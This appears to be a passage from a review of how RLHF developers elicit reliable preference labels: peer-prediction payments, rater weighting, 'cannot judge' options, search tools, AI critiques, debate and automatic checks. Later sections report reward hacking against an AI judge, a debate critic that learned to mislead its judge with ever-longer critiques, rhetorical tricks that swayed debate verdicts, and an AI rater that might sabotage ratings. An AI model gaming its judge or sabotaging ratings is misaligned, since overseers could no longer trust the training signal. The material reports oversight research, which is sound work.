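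In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for comparisons, including those used in RLHF. Suppose a rater says that *a* is better than *b*. The employer looks at two other raters, one who compared a third answer *c* with *b* and one who compared *c* with *a*. If *a* really is better than *b*, then *c* is more likely to beat *b* than to beat *a*. The rater gets 2 points if the others say that *c* beats *b* but loses to *a*, loses 2 points if they say the opposite, and gets nothing otherwise. If all raters always click on the first answer, they earn nothing. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and it pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy.

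### When a shared cue pays better than judgement

That last guarantee assumes that a rater's honest judgement is the only thing she notices about the answers, but she can also see which one is longer. Suppose honest labels match the true order of quality 70% of the time. With three answers in random order, an honest rater earns about 0.11 points per comparison under Chen and colleagues' payment scheme. If all raters choose the longer answer instead, their labels are perfectly consistent with one another and each rater earns 0.67 points.

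*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes the same problem with students who grade essays. In its example, 80% of essays are either good and well written or bad and badly written. Graders can judge quality with 70% reliability, writing with 90%, and length, which is unrelated to quality, with certainty. The table follows from these numbers.

| What graders judge | Two graders agree | One grader is right about quality | Majority of ten is right about quality |
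| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 58% | 70% | 90% |
| Writing | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Paying graders to agree with each other rewards judging essays by length the most and by quality the least. A single grader does slightly better by looking at the writing than by trying to judge the argument. But ten graders who look at the writing all misjudge the same well-written bad essays, so adding more graders doesn't correct the error.

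Raters who can't judge quality at all have even more reason to misreport. Their honest judgements agree only by chance, so they can agree more often only by following a cue such as length, tone or the number of citations. Experts also have reason to hide what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert paid for agreeing with others would earn more by saying Florida, even though she knows the answer is Maine.

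Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that better payment formulas can't fully solve this. Their proof covers schemes that use only raters' reports, with no advance knowledge of how honest judgements are distributed. Such schemes can't distinguish reports based on quality from reports based on length. Under any of them, all raters would sometimes be better off reporting the easy cue, length, because careful judgement takes effort and earns no more. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring each one by how well its answer helps to predict the others' answers, but models trained on similar data may share cues too.

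### Paying for knowledge that others lack

Gao and colleagues recommend trusted checks with flat pay. A trusted judge checks a random share of the work, raters earn a reward there for matching the judge, and everything else pays a fixed rate. A rater's pay doesn't depend on what other raters do, so careful work can be her best strategy whatever they report. Suppose care costs her the equivalent of 2 dollars per comparison, and raises her chance of matching the judge from 50% to 90%. With a reward of 50 dollars for a match, the judge has to check

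2 / (50 × 0.4) = 10%

of the comparisons. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to this scheme wouldn't reduce the number of checks for any of the methods they examined, and could increase it. Peer prediction has to draw each rater away from a shortcut that pays well as long as others use it. With flat pay there is no such pull.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose a method that doesn't need a trusted judge. They assume that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. For example, a careful grader can guess the score that somebody would give after glancing at the grammar. Raters report their own judgement and, if they can, the judgements they expect from less careful raters. The system then pays more for agreement that superficial cues don't already explain. Some versions require advance knowledge of which kinds of information are more valuable, while another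 estimates this from a large number of tasks. All of them require some raters who know more than others.

The truth serum's logic can also help choose an answer. If 30% of people say Maine but people predicted, on average, that only 10% would, Maine is "surprisingly popular", and the method picks it even though most people said Florida. MIT News reports that this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests that included general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. The rule requires a minority who know the answer and expect others to get it wrong.

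### What raters do in practice

Laboratory and classroom evidence on these payments is mixed. Gao and colleagues count three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. They also describe a peer-grading system with trusted checks and flat pay that worked well over three years in a large university class.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested whether people claim knowledge they don't have. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones. Paying raters this way might also discourage them from bluffing, although people generally know whether they recognise a name and may not know whether they have understood a proof.

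Carelessness is harder to measure in real preference data. The noise rates above 20% that Liu and colleagues cite could come from raters who didn't try, raters who found the comparison too hard, or honest differences of taste.

A rater who hands the work to an AI would be hard to catch with most of these methods. The AI will probably answer easy test questions correctly, and it can give the same label each time it sees a pair. If several raters use the same AI, they will agree with one another more than careful people do, so paying for agreement will reward them. Their labels may not look unusual, since Jha found that three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

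Better incentives also can't give raters an ability they lack. Wen and colleagues' raters earned more for correct judgments but still accepted most of the trained AI's wrong answers about stories.

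## What helps raters judge answers beyond their own expertise?

Developers can choose better raters, let raters say they can't tell, give them help, or stop relying on their judgement. Help with finding evidence has the best experimental support. Advice that includes a verdict is riskier, because raters tend to follow it even when it is wrong. Methods that rely only on raters' labels can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

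### Choosing and weighting raters

Sending each pair of answers to someone who knows the subject could help, but experts are expensive, and Jha found that they often disagree with one another. The developer also has to know which pairs need an expert.

An AI system's confidence can help decide whether people or the AI should judge an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI fact-checker researched each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the same verdict. When its confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences, they used the majority verdict of non-specialists recruited online instead. On those sentences, the people's verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. Over all the sentences, people alone were right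 80.6% of the time, the AI alone 87.7%, and the combination 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which probably makes the combination look slightly more accurate than it is.

This kind of routing can't find mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The reported figures imply that the AI got about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences wrong, and no person looked at those.

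A developer can instead keep all the raters and give more weight to the reliable ones. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first prefers answer *a* and the other two prefer *b*. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of *a* are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1,

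although *b* won the vote.

The developer doesn't know these percentages in advance, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from the labels with a method from the 1970s.

1. Start with a guess at the true label for each pair, such as the majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often she gives each label (*a*, *b* or a tie) when the true label is *a*, when it is *b* and when it is a tie.
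3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A rater's reliability score is her average rate of giving the right label. Huang and colleagues then drop tied pairs and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With the scaling constant in their formula set to 1, a pair gets a weight of about 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split 3–2, and 0.88 if they are unanimous.

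The method measures reliability by agreement, so it fails when most raters share the same error. Suppose four raters always choose the tidier of two proofs, a mathematician always chooses the correct one, and the tidier proof is correct in 60% of pairs. Because the four always agree with one another, the method estimates their reliability at 100% and the mathematician's at 60%. In fact, the four are 60% reliable and the mathematician is 100% reliable. The method gives the most weight to pairs on which all five agree and the least to the mathematician's objections.

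Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show the same problem in the mathematics. They give each rater *k* a trust value α, which can be negative, and write the probability that she prefers *a* as

σ(α<sub>k</sub> × (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

If every score and every trust value changes sign, the two minus signs cancel and the probabilities stay the same, so the labels alone can't show whether most raters are right or most are wrong. The method assumes that reliable raters outnumber those who are systematically wrong. In simulations where they did, it picked the correct direction about 99% of the time. If the tidier proof were usually the wrong one, the method would reverse the mathematician's labels.

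A few trusted answers can show which raters are reliable. If the developer knew the correct choice for 50 of the pairs, the mathematician would get all 50 right and the others about 30. Pakzad-Hurson's penalties for families who disagree with the pooled view of a school would also fall on families who are right when most families believe a false rumour. Weighting raters has no counterpart in Deferred Acceptance, where each family ranks schools only for its own child.

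The measured benefits are modest. A small Llama model trained with Huang and colleagues' method beat an older GPT-4 model in 46.6% of comparisons on one benchmark, up from 43.7% with ordinary training, but a Qwen model did slightly worse on the same test. The gains were largest for a training method that was unstable on one of the datasets. Language models picked the winners in these tests, and their choices may not match which answers were correct.

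### Letting raters say they can't tell

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let raters record indifference, because indifference seems to provide no useful information about the two answers. But forcing a choice loses information. Suppose 100 raters compare two pieces of advice about a drug. Twenty know the drug and choose the correct advice. The other 80 can't tell which is correct, and if they have to choose anyway, the dataset won't record that they couldn't tell.

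| What the other 80 do | Votes for *a* and *b* | What the developer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | 60–40 | A slight preference for *a* |
| Mostly pick *b*, which sounds more confident (60 of the 80) | 40–60 | A slight preference for *b* |
| Say that they can't judge | 20–0 | A clear preference for *a*, and a pair that most raters can't judge |

In the first two cases, the result looks like an ordinary difference of taste. In the third, the developer also learns that the pair should go to people who know about drugs.

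*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty, and tracking how often they do. A high rate may mean the item is ambiguous or the criteria are unclear.

Rating forms should offer "cannot judge" and "equally good" as separate options, because a tie is evidence that the two scores should be close, while an admission of ignorance is no evidence about the scores. The two often get mixed up. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a button for ties, but another button covers both "both bad" and "cannot judge". Huang and colleagues define a tie as a judgement that both answers are equally good, but later treat it as a sign of uncertainty or indifference.

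Many recorded preferences may be little more than guesses. When Huang and colleagues accounted for reliability, the share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties on Chatbot Arena are most common between language models of similar quality, so discarding them exaggerates the differences between models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" labels because people had often reversed the slight preferences.

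An "unsure" button helps only if people can tell when they don't know the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants in an experiment on debates between AI systems how confident they were in their final answers. Overall, 61.3% of the answers were right. Of the 27.6% given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. The rest must have been right about 56% of the time, not much better than chance. Very confident answers were therefore more likely to be right, but a quarter of them were still wrong.

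Dropping answers marked "unsure" leaves the reward model with fewer labels on the questions people find hard, unless someone better able to judge can supply them. A rater who is paid by the item can also click "unsure" to save time. Jain and colleagues offered a "can't confidently assess" option but asked raters to avoid it, and counted it as a wrong answer. This discourages shirking but also pushes honest raters to guess.

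The closest parallel in school choice is Kloosterman and Troyan's state-learning mechanism, which lets students report that they are uninformed. Those students have to trust the district to choose well for them, but a rater takes no such risk because she doesn't bear the consequences of which answer wins.

### Search tools and AI advice

Raters can often judge much more if they can look things up. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public comparisons that people and language models had relabelled. In one experiment, the same people relabelled three similar batches under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each batch.

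| What the raters had | Average reward-model score | Gain over the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three batches could differ by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise, but the gain of 3.2 probably isn't. The rules required raters to look up factual claims and to use a language model to run code. They could consult language models, but couldn't leave the decision to them.

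A second comparison from the same project looks more impressive and is easier to misread.

| Who labelled | Agreement on "objective" pairs | Agreement on "subjective" pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

These percentages measure agreement with earlier labels, not how often the answers were correct. People made those labels with the help of search engines and language models, which favors methods that also combine people with language models. "Objective" here means that the pair isn't controversial, but people can agree on a wrong answer. The reward-model scores are better evidence because some of the benchmarks behind them have answers that a program can check.

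The effect of help depends on what the rater is shown. Jain and colleagues showed groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for the 280 sentences it was unsure about. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were 79.3% accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On sentences it had misjudged, they did about as well as unassisted raters (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached about 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

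Majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. But in a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry on 122 questions where an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, and with its help people got only about a quarter of those right.

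Advice from an AI that knows more than the rater can still help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court paperwork, the AI beat unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they had to check. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and for most requirements they did better than the AI alone. This may have worked because reviewers can check a court filing against a list of requirements. Mistakes are harder to catch in a long argument with no such list. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how difficult it is to help people who have already seen the output of an AI that they know is usually right.

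Another approach is to break an answer into pieces that a rater can judge separately. *DxHF* (2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4 to split both answers into single claims, puts the most relevant claims first and links similar claims across the two answers. A rater can then see, for example, that the answers give different doses of a drug, and look up the dose. This should work best for answers that are collections of facts, and less well for proofs, where every line can look plausible even though the argument leaves out a case.

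Search tools and claim lists are similar to the lists of nearby high schools that New York gave families. But raters have less reason than families to use such help, unless someone pays them for the extra time.

### Critiques and debate

An AI critic might point out flaws in an answer that a rater can't find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by language models helped people spot flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find bugs in code, although it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT on its own.

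In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. If it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one, training the debaters to win would also train them to be truthful. In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. It helped less when the judge could see everything but found it hard to evaluate, which is the more relevant case here.

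Carro and colleagues tested that case on 507 people, using little-known scientific and technical topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
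| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate gains are statistically significant, but the comparison with the single adviser is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points behind the single-adviser group and finished nine points ahead. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, that final gap could easily arise by chance. Even after the debate, individual judges weren't clearly better than a coin toss. Combining several judges' votes seems more promising, but letting judges discuss the debate with one another didn't help.

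A skilled speaker can also win a debate on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks were used to defend both innocent suspects and culprits, and they moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick may work less well. But training a debater to win would likewise select for effective tricks.

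Experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on programming and logic problems, where the weaker model in each of five pairs judged the stronger one's answers. A critic helped the judge in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

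Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense for human raters too. A critic who knows no more than the rater can add little, and a rater who can't check a criticism can only decide whether to believe it. Elasky and colleagues also cite a study of several oversight methods, including debate, in which all of them worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

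In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell, the pattern Wen and colleagues had looked for with human raters. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with an automatic answer checker instead of the judge reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

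In early runs, the critic learned to mislead the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. They think debate training will probably produce this kind of manipulation by default unless developers restrict the players. All the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how human raters would cope.

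Families have never had anything quite like a debate between schools. In Charlotte's old guide, each school described itself favourably, so the guide was closer to a set of single advisers.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

A proof checker or a set of unit tests replaces the rater. In the DeepMind experiment, the answer checker beat both versions of the AI judge. But it compared only final answers, so a lucky guess with bad reasoning would pass. The gap between performance on training problems and on new ones was also larger with the checker than with an AI judge, so even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns something general.

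When raters rely on a check such as a unit test, someone still has to decide whether it tests the right thing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers who supervise coding agents assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests. A person who can't judge a program may also be unable to judge whether its tests are adequate.

AI judges can assess answers that no program can check, and they work best when experts have already supplied the answers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with the expert's own answer and a supporting passage. Language models wrote 2,400 answers, and an AI judge compared them with the experts' answers and the passages. For half of the test cases, the researchers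 removed the supporting passage and told the models to use only the remaining text. The researchers then knew, without asking a lawyer, that the models should decline to answer.

This approach spreads a small amount of expert work over many comparisons, but it only works for questions that experts have already answered. When the researchers repeated the labelling with other AI judges, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed. Agreement among AI judges, like agreement among human raters, doesn't prove that they are right.

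AI judges share many of their mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%. If their errors were independent, three judges of that quality would reach about 97% by majority vote. In the Skywork project, filtering comparisons with language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while adding human labelling made it 2.3 points better than the starting model. Those language models are now well behind the best available, so the gap may have narrowed.

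Kenton and colleagues list tasks that still have no reliable check, including summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate overall, because an AI rater might sabotage the ratings and somebody has to be able to check it. They also argue that people are by definition the better judges of what people prefer.

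That last argument applies less widely than it seems to, because a preference between two answers often rests on beliefs about facts. A patient is the authority on how much risk she would accept to be free of pain, but she can easily be wrong about which treatment is riskier. If a developer asks only which advice she prefers, her label mixes her tolerance for risk with her beliefs about the treatments. The developer could instead check the medical claims separately and ask her only about the trade-off between risk and pain.
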